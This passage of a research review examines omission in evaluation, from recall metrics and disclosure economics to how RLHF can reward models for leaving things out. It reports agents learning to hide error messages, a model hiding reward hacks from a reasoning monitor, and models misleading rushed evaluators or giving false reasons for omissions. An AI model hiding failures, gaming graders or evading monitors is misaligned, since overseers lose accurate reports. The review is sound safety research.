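where S is the number of supported facts in the answer and K is the number the evaluator requires for full marks. Wei and colleagues combined recall with precision using the harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. For an answer with N claims and no more than K supported facts, the combined score simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K).

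With K set to 10, the full ten-claim answer now has an expected score of 2 × 8.6 ÷ 20 = 0.86. Dropping the doubtful claim lowers that to 2 × 8.1 ÷ 19, or about 0.853, so the model does slightly better by keeping it. More generally, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The cut-off here is about 0.43, which is lower than the 0.9 under precision alone but still gives the model a reason to leave out wild guesses.

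The incentive to include more disappears once an answer has K supported facts. Recall can't rise above 1, so any further claim affects only precision, and the averaging problem returns. Dejl and colleagues point out that a suitable K is hard to choose and that the formula doesn't identify which facts are missing. A summary of the reading research could reach K = 10 with facts about the pupils, the lessons and the test, without mentioning the third trial.

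Dejl and colleagues' own score avoids a fixed number by taking the relevant facts from a collection of source texts and calculating the share that the answer covers. Each covered fact adds the same amount, so leaving out a relevant fact always lowers the score. But this works only if the collection contains the key information, and the score doesn't penalise false claims, so it needs to be paired with a precision measure. They tried three ways of finding the missing facts. The simplest, which prompts a language model to list what the answer covers and what it lacks, worked surprisingly well, though it was less robust and harder to interpret.

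*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that most work on the accuracy of long answers has measured precision, with fewer studies of recall. Reiter, a language generation researcher, makes a related complaint in *Dont ignore omissions!*. He searched the papers from ACL 2025, a major language processing conference, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". The count is crude, because researchers who study omissions often call the subject recall, coverage or completeness, but it fits the greater attention to precision.

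Newer recall measures are also meant to account for importance. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of reference facts from documents retrieved for each question and gives important facts more weight. Leaving out the contrary trial should therefore lower the score more than leaving out the name of the test.

A model can have low recall even when it isn't leaving out facts to protect its precision. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) had five models explain events in motor races from supplied data. When the researchers told the models to state every fact the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved. The models wrote more without adding the facts that mattered. In open-ended race summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 42% of the relevant facts, and the data supported only 49% of what it wrote.

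### Why silence might not pay

So far, the evaluator has taken each output at face value. In 1981, two economists assumed a skeptical evaluator instead and concluded that hiding information should be pointless.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can label the box or leave it blank, but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If the label says "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer assumes the worst that the label allows, so the seller may as well state the exact number.

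Suppose eleven reading programmes each had a follow-up test a year later, and the results would earn them different marks, one for each whole number from 0 to 10. Each author knows their programme's result and can publish it or leave it out. Readers start by assuming that an unpublished result is average.

| Step | What readers assume about a missing result | Results that authors now gain by publishing | Results still missing |
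|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each time authors with better results publish them, the average of the results still missing falls, which gives the next group a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Eventually only an author whose programme has a mark of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the evaluator can infer that mark from the missing result. Under the inferred-value rule, the evaluator's guess keeps falling until no author can score higher by withholding a result than by publishing it.

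Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In Milgrom's proof, the buyer never ends up valuing the product below what the full data would justify, because the salesman can always reveal everything. The buyer also knows how salesmen behave, so the buyer's valuations are right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

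If evaluators behaved like these buyers, they wouldn't need to ask for caveats or contrary findings. Authors would volunteer them.

### What unravelling requires

The argument holds only if authors can't lie. In Grossman's example, the seller can leave the label blank but can't write "100 apples" on an empty box.

For silence to backfire, the information must also be easy to give and to verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who can easily say where he trained but might have to give a patient four years of medical education to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. Grossman shows that when quality is hard to prove, a seller can offer a full warranty against failure instead, and buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less. Someone writing a report usually can't offer anything similar.

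Evaluators also have to know that the author has the information. Suppose eleven more programmes never had a follow-up test but would also have averaged 5, and readers can't tell them apart from programmes whose authors are hiding a result. If authors with marks of 0 to 4 stay silent too, the 16 silent programmes average (55 + 10) ÷ 16, or about 4.06. An author with a mark of 4 then does slightly better by staying silent, while one with a mark of 5 does better by publishing. The unravelling stops there, so the bad results stay hidden among programmes that have nothing to report, and readers underrate the untested programmes.

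Milgrom notes that his main result assumes a buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". To verify that statement, a grader would need to see the author's notes and failed analyses as well as the finished report.

The result also changes in another version of Milgrom's model, where the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, fewer than the salesman has. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer expects this and assumes that each missing piece is no better than the weakest one shown. If the salesman reports fewer than k, the buyer assumes the worst about everything missing. A page limit therefore gives authors an excuse for leaving out weak items only if they fill the space allowed.

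For silence to backfire, the buyer also has to know what could have been on the label. Grossman's buyers can see that the box might hold 100 apples, but a reader who has never heard of follow-up tests won't wonder why a report doesn't mention one. Most people treated the briefly described camera the same way.

### Readers who aren't suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling theory in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so they fell well short of the full disclosure that the theory predicts.

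How much the senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate. The receivers also acted on their own beliefs, but many overestimated how good the hidden information was, and senders profited from that mistake.

This setting favoured the theory because the game was simple and receivers knew from its rules that information could be withheld. Someone reading a report has to notice unaided that something is missing. If many people are too trusting even in the game, omission neglect will probably make them more so outside the laboratory.

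Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be more sceptical when they keep finding out what was withheld. In the stock-picking experiments, practice rounds nearly eliminated the opposite fault, unwarranted pessimism, so feedback can evidently correct both errors.

The senders and the presenters who added a free song to an iPod could both have been following the same simple rule of showing good news and hiding bad news, even if the senders may look shrewder. That rule works when an evaluator adds, but only partly when an evaluator averages.

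### How often the evaluator has to notice

An omission can backfire only if the evaluator notices it, so cutting an item is a gamble. Consider again the report with four items worth 9 each. Suppose an evaluator who notices that the fifth item is missing assumes it is worth 0, as Grossman's buyers would, while one who doesn't notice averages the rest. The report then gets 6.83 if the evaluator notices the gap and 8.2 otherwise.

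| True value of the fifth item | Rating if included | Gain from cutting it, if unnoticed | Loss from cutting it, if noticed | Cutting pays if the evaluator notices less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.83 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 27% of the time |
| 3 | 7.33 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 63% of the time |
| 1 | 7.00 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 88% of the time |

A sceptical evaluator who notices half of all gaps would deter authors from hiding the mediocre item but not the two bad ones. When the evaluator assumes the worst about a gap, an author loses less by hiding a worse item, so suspicion is least effective against the omissions that matter most. A larger deduction for noticed gaps would help, but it would also penalise authors who had nothing to hide.

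Evaluators can be poor at noticing gaps. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. The best of Fox and colleagues' eight main judge designs flagged notes with a missing fact only slightly more often than clean ones. At rates like these, cutting even the item worth 6 would leave the expected score about the same with the physicians and raise it with the AI judge. These comparisons are rough because neither study measured how much a noticed gap lowers a score.

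Readers are more likely to notice some omissions than others, however. If a maths teacher says nothing about an applicant's mathematics, the omission is easy to notice, but a head teacher who reads that two trials succeeded has no particular reason to ask about a third.

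## Do models trained on evaluators' scores learn to leave things out?

A language model can learn in training to leave out a weak result without having to work out or guess, as a human author must, that the cut will raise its score. The developer has the model write many outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it writes more outputs like those that scored well. This is reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from human preferences. If summaries without the third reading trial score higher on average, the trained model will write more of them, even if it first left the trial out by chance.

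Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to how it wrote before training. If training reaches the best result under that penalty, the odds that the model omits an item become

new odds = old odds × e^(d ÷ c)

where d is the average number of points the omission gains, c is the strength of the penalty, and e is about 2.718. Take again the report with four items worth 9 each and a fifth worth 3. Cutting the fifth gained 0.87 points if the evaluator missed the gap and lost 0.50 if the evaluator noticed it. With an evaluator who notices 30% of the time, the omission gains 0.46 points on average. Suppose the model originally omits the item in one report out of ten, and c is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds by about 10, from 1:9 to 10:9, so the model omits the item in 53% of reports. With an evaluator who always notices, the same training would bring omissions below 1%.

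This calculation requires that the model occasionally omits the item to begin with and that the omission changes the score. It doesn't depend on the model's goals or knowledge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help researchers find out whether a grader's scores favour an omission.

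### Training on what the evaluator can see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF produces when the evaluator sees only part of what happened, which they call partial observability. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer after a web search usually hasn't seen the pages the chatbot read.

In their model, an AI agent carries out a task and the evaluator sees a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what the agent might have done and averages the value of the possibilities. Given two logs, A and B, the evaluator prefers A with probability

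1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are those averages and b measures how consistently the evaluator picks the log with the higher one. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues write J for the true average value of a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and J_obs for its apparent value. It follows from their definitions that

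J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent's work, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it.

They define two faults, each by comparing one policy with another. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J, so it gets the evaluator to underestimate it less but does worse work. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

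The paper's main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It compares a policy with the highest true value to one with the highest apparent value, which is the kind RLHF selects, when neither is best by both measures. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value equals true value plus E⁺ − E⁻, and the second policy looks better than the first although it is worse, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for it. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

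Lang and colleagues call an agent deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, even without intent to deceive. Like Grossman's seller, the agent can't lie, so it can mislead the evaluator only through what the log shows and leaves out.

The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the selected policy is, and it doesn't apply if some policy is best on both measures. Real evaluators also don't average over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues consider their evaluator optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. J and J_obs would be equal if the evaluator, like Milgrom's buyers, reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's exact policy. Someone rating a model in training would find this hard, because the policy keeps changing.

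### The hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress any error messages during the CUDA installation, and a hidden failure loses a further r points because the user would rather know about it.

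If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing them or tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely, r is 1, and CUDA installs successfully half the time. The two possibilities are worth 1 and −5, so the evaluator values the log at their average, −2. A log that shows the failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore makes the agent's work look 2 points better, even to an evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid one.

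| Policy | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy, although the second is the best. In general, when trying CUDA is worthwhile, training favours hiding errors if the evaluator thinks the probability that a quiet log hides a failure is below 5 ÷ (5 + r), where r is how much more the user minds a hidden failure than a visible one. If r is 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a quiet log hides a failure before training favoured showing errors. If r is 0, training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator is certain that a quiet log hides a failure.

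Strong suspicion can cause the opposite fault. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Training then selects an agent that tries to install CUDA with errors showing, because the evaluator rates a visible failure above a quiet log. That agent's true value is −2.5. An evaluator who always assumes the worst about a missing item could similarly teach a model to run pointless checks just to report them.

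When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, the agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the formula predicts. Telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator believed led to the best policy in three of their four test cases, but not in the case in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the algorithm can't learn separate values for those two successes from the evaluator's choices. The experiments confirm the arithmetic for a small task and an artificial evaluator, but they don't show how often language models learn to hide errors.

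### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that is closer to real practice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the run, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was hacking much less.

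These percentages measure different things, but a rough estimate can put them on one scale. Of 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned about 89 and not mentioned about 11. If the number of hacks grew as fast as the associated features, there would be 126 at the end, with about 80 mentioned and 46 not. By this estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model mostly wrote less about its hacks and stopped mentioning only some of them.

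The mechanism is the same as with the hidden error. Hacking still raised the score and mentioning the hack lowered it, so the model scored highest by hacking without mentioning it. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The 26% rise is harder to attribute to the penalty, because models can discover more shortcuts as training goes on whether or not anyone grades their reasoning.

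This was one small run that Google didn't use for any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other runs. The figures also don't show whether the model considered the shortcut and left it out of its reasoning, or no longer needed to write anything down before taking it. The omission was in the reasoning, which a user may never read, and a model could leave a shortcut out there but admit it in its final answer, or do the reverse. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

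Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports similar accidents at Anthropic, another AI developer, which exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that the models learned to leave anything out, since that depends on whether what they wrote lowered their scores.

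### Training on people's approval

The most relevant experiment on final outputs is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It compared language models before and after ordinary RLHF, without encouraging them to mislead anyone. In one task, the models chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote a program.

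They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they simulated a hurried human grader. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem.

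Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. In all three cases, people approved more outputs after the model's training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
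|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't have caused the rise.

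According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained question-answering models learned to defend wrong answers by cherry-picking evidence, leaving out the parts of the passage that count against the answer. But they also invented evidence and argued from subtly mistaken claims about causes, and the acceptance rates don't separate the effects of each. The models may also have learned to sound more confident, which Hosking and colleagues found is enough to make raters overlook errors. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how much omission contributes.

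The programs are a slightly clearer case of leaving things out. After training, the models wrote programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed on other inputs. The reward covered only the easiest tests, so failing on harder inputs didn't lower it. The models also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and their code was harder to read.

The models in this study had only 7 billion parameters and predate the reasoning models of 2026. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits. They would presumably have caught more with longer to read each passage, but raters who score many outputs are often rushed too.

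### Instruction, temptation or a simple gap

A model can leave out an important fact because training rewarded the omission, because someone told it to, or because it did an incomplete job. The output can look the same in all three cases. Lang and colleagues mention that OpenAI's report on o1 says the model sometimes omits important information, but that doesn't show which of these was the cause.

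Luikham compared omission in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, with and without instructions to be honest or to deceive. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a user's question about it. Prompts without such instructions described an incentive to deceive. GPT-4.1 Mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for omission and for fabrication (stating something false).

| Prompt | Average omission score | Average fabrication score |
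|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Incentive but no instruction | 49.7 | 6.2 |
| Told to deceive | 80.2 | 92.8 |

The model could deceive by omission or by fabrication when asked to. When it was only given an incentive to deceive, it left things out far more than it made things up. But the omission and fabrication scenarios were different, so the omission scenarios may simply have been more tempting. The judge was occasionally strict about missing details, but this probably explains only a small part of the 49.7, since the judge gave honest answers an average of 1.1.

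Those low scores are also evidence against incompleteness as the main explanation. The model had the fact in its prompt and included it when told to be honest. By contrast, the models that explained motor races had no reason to hide anything, so their omissions look like ordinary gaps.

Luikham also looked for signs of deception in the model's activations. He computed two directions that separate omissive answers from honest ones, one for instructed omission and one for uninstructed omission. The cosine similarity between them was 0.44, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. Pushing the model away from the instructed direction lowered its uninstructed omission score from 49.7 to 17.4, so the two kinds of omission seem to have something in common. But a classifier trained only on instructed answers correctly labelled just 39% of uninstructed omissions. Studying instructed omission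 may therefore teach researchers how to reduce uninstructed omission, but not how to recognise it.

None of this shows that training caused the uninstructed omissions, because Luikham didn't compare the model with a version from before preference training. One would expect this pattern if graders had penalized false statements more reliably than omissions, as the AI judges in Fox and colleagues' tests did. The model could also have picked it up from human writing, since people often leave out awkward facts without lying about them.

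### Reasons that models keep to themselves

A model can also leave out the reason for its own answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to avoid him, either for a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, or for an extreme one, hatred of humans. Across 50 such lists, the share of answers that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%.

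The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. An answer counted as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason and presented it as its own.

| Model | Disclosed a mild reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Instead of giving the real reason, the models often gave a false and unrelated one, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields. The table may understate disclosure, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers appear to have asked the question even when the item had stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain.

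The difference between the columns is more informative than the low rates. Qwen3-235B could usually report a mild reason, so its failure to report extreme ones wasn't a general inability to report what was in its reasoning. It left out the reasons that would have looked worse, which is consistent with selective omission. But developers also train models not to produce hateful statements, so the model may have been avoiding those in particular rather than omitting anything that would lower its score. The researchers planted the reasons and didn't compare models before and after training, so the experiment can't show where the behavior came from.

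### Research papers that report only the best result

The same problem affects AI systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results. If a system tests 20 ineffective reading programmes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper that reports only one apparent success and omits the other 19 tests can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct.

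*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research systems for this kind of selection after the fact and for three other faults, such as misusing measures of performance. It found several failures of varying severity that a reader could easily overlook. The cause may be quite different from the one in Google's training run. If a designer has a system run many experiments and write up the highest-scoring one, the selection is part of the procedure, and a language model inside the system needn't have learned to leave anything out. Luo and colleagues detected the faults far more effectively with the systems' logs and code than with the finished papers alone.

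## How can an evaluation be made to count what is missing?

The simplest remedy is to tell the evaluator to look for omissions. Fox and colleagues tried this with their judges of clinical notes. They also tried a different answer format, repeated votes, new wording and an automated search for a better prompt. Each change affected how often the judges flagged notes, but none produced what the researchers call usable detection. To meet that standard, a judge must flag notes with an omission more often than clean ones, by more than chance, while flagging no more than 10% of the clean notes.

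### Fixes that mostly made judges stricter

Asking the judge to check completeness as well as support raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average. Replacing a yes/no verdict with a score from 0 to 10 added about the same, and asking eight times instead of once added 0.04.

A test on the medical texts with physician-labelled errors, none of them omissions, helps explain why the instruction helps so little. When the researchers added a demand for completeness to the prompt, the share of flawed texts that the judge flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but the share of sound texts it flagged also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge became stricter with both kinds of text and no better at telling them apart.

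One change of wording did help. The researchers' company already used a judge whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%, but then adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. False alarms were unchanged at 12.1%, still above the researchers' limit.

The automated search used GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better. The best rewrite for one judge gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on 47 consultations not used in the search. The winning prompt from an earlier search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This seemed to achieve little, but the judge had to answer almost immediately and had no room to write the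 list. When the judge later had room, the same prompt became one of the two best detectors.

### Turning a gap into a list of questions

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many specific questions, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" A judge can answer a specific question by searching the note, but has nothing to look up when asked whether anything is missing.

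1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and a further check looks again for any fact marked absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

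Hiding the note in the first step stops it from setting the criteria in the way the bicycle descriptions set them for Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' students. The grades in the second step follow a written rubric. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could change what the next clinician does, or could remove a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if getting it wrong would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one.

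On the held-back notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. Flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts caught only 7.6%, using the same verdicts and at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes that share, so clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

Weighting the average would help only a little. If 10 of 38 facts were critical and counted triple, omitting one critical fact would lower the score by about 5%, compared with 3% under equal weights.

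The table compares the pipeline with the best ordinary judge and with the prompt from the early search, with reasoning allowed. The prompt's rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Paired discrimination, added or altered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.94 |
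| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.66 |
| Single prompt that lists facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.98 |

The single prompt caught more omissions and cost about a tenth as much per note ($0.046 compared with $0.45). But it returns only a number, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact, which is far more useful to whoever corrects the note. The pipeline also needs a second judge to catch false statements, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any true facts.

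Both methods still miss most omissions. They do better on critical ones: the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. Widening the pipeline's rule to include supporting facts raised its overall detection rate to 59.0%, but the pipeline then also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes routinely leave out such facts.

The researchers chose both rules after seeing some of the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. This doesn't seem to have affected the pipeline's result much, because the pipeline caught 27.8% of the omissions in notes that weren't used to choose the rules.

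### The list, or more time to think?

The pipeline makes many model calls per note, so it might do better just because it uses more computation. Fox and colleagues tested this on the held-back notes.

| What the judge had | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reasoning | 0.57 |
| The same, with a list of facts | 0.63 |
| The same, with reasoning | 0.67 |
| The same, with both | 0.70 |
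| A separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.79 |

Reasoning helped, but a judge with both reasoning and the list still did worse than one that had to give a verdict on each fact. The list alone accounts for roughly a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. These shares are approximate because the two rows with a list and an overall score come from single runs.

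Reasoning also helped some prompts much more than others. A carefully written prompt with eight worked examples gained only 0.01. The prompt from the early search gained 0.12 but reached only 0.67, the same as a plain prompt with reasoning, so its instruction to list the facts may not improve how well it ranks notes. The prompt was useful because it gave nearly all clean notes exactly 10, which allowed a simple cut-off. The researchers didn't test whether a plain prompt with reasoning would do the same.

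### Is the test circular?

To build their benchmark, Fox and colleagues listed each transcript's facts and then removed one from a note. The pipeline also lists each transcript's facts, so it might do well only because its lists resemble the benchmark's, especially since both relied on some of the same models.

The researchers reply that a cruder fact-listing method did just as well on the same notes (0.80), although it used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts. They also ran their own extraction on 27 consultations for which people had already listed the important facts, and it recovered 646 of the 650. A physician reviewed ten notes that the pipeline and the best ordinary judge had assessed differently, without knowing which assessment came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

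These replies deal with the narrow form of the objection, although the physician's verdict is weaker than it looks because the physician co-wrote the paper. They don't answer the broader worry that the researchers had edited the clean notes until they matched a list of facts, so any method that checks such a list will find little wrong with them.

Real notes avoid this problem, but the methods performed less well on them. Among notes from commercial AI scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which a checking panel had confirmed no fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers chose a new cut-off for the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with confirmed omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, while the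 ordinary judge caught 29.9%, with a rate of 9.8%. Listing the facts still seems to help, but anyone who adopts the method will have to set the cut-off using their own documents.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both methods fail when a note loses its main statement of a fact but repeats the fact elsewhere. The benchmark has 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four.

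A careful reader can still find the fact, but in 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the remaining mention was under a different heading. An allergy might be missing from the patient's history, for instance, and appear only where the note explains the choice of antibiotic. Someone who checks only the history will miss it, so whether this counts as a fault depends on how people use the document. Checking each section against a list of what it should contain might catch these cases, but nobody has tested that on the benchmark.

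### Other ways to supply the list

A transcript contains nearly everything that belongs in a clinical note. Most outputs have no such source, so evaluators use other lists.

A reference answer is the most convenient standard to compare an output against, but it can have gaps too. The clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked differed from their transcripts in an average of 7 to 11 material ways each. A reference can also make a judge fault harmless differences. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, when judges were shown the source article, a larger share of their complaints about news summaries pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. These results suggest that references work best for such questions, but the tests covered errors in general, so they are only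 indirect evidence about omissions.

Dejl and colleagues, who draw the list from source texts, compared their simple prompt with two more elaborate methods. The first splits the output and the sources into single statements, discards the irrelevant ones, and counts a source statement as covered if something in the output implies it. This is slow because it compares nearly every statement with every other. With 20 statements in the output and 60 in the sources, it needs 5,940 comparisons. The second turns the texts into questions, answers each one from the sources and from the output, and compares the results.

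One test of these methods used questions on which two Wikipedia passages contradict each other. People had labelled whether each answer used neither passage, one or both, so the test resembles checking whether a summary reports contrary evidence. Across this and a second dataset, the best version of the simple prompt agreed with the labels 85% of the time and the best version of the question method 81%. The question method depended much less on which model ran it. The two methods also gave quite different scores to the same answers. On 500 questions from Reddit, the model with the most complete answers scored 0.71 by one method and 0.83 by the other, so it would meet a pass mark of 0.8 under only one of them.

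Because these metrics count all relevant statements equally, they share the problem of the diluted average. They also treat every claim in the sources as true, so an answer loses marks for sensibly leaving out a false one.

Written rubrics can cover things that no source states, such as a duty to mention risks, but models aren't yet good at writing them. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with ones that people had written for the same tasks. The best method, which had some human-written criteria to start from, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. The models' rubrics also had roughly twice the human rubrics' share of criteria that hardly mattered. In one example, the human rubric required the answer to say that the request wasn't feasible, while the model's rubric checked for things like particular software libraries, so an answer could pass it without giving the user that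 warning.

A poor rubric may be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### Sorting and checking the items

Any list that goes beyond the essentials needs a grade of importance for each item. Xie and colleagues told judges to ignore trivial omissions. They call a fact critical if it directly answers the user's question and leaving it out would seriously weaken the answer.

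People can apply such grades fairly consistently. When an independent clinician used Fox and colleagues' rubric to grade 12 faults in real notes, 9 grades matched the existing ones and 3 were one grade away. The pipeline's own grades were less reliable. The physician author regraded 10 facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical and at first agreed with that grade for only 1, then for 6 after considering more context. All 10 still seemed clinically important, so the flags were useful even where the grade was too high.

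Judges also make errors when they check individual items. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. It marked 10.4% of absent items as present and 0.1% of present items as absent. The test was deliberately hard, often replacing a missing item with a similar-sounding sentence. Five of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of the 85 errors, so Zhu recommends reporting error rates for each item. Rewriting a few bad items could remove many of the errors.

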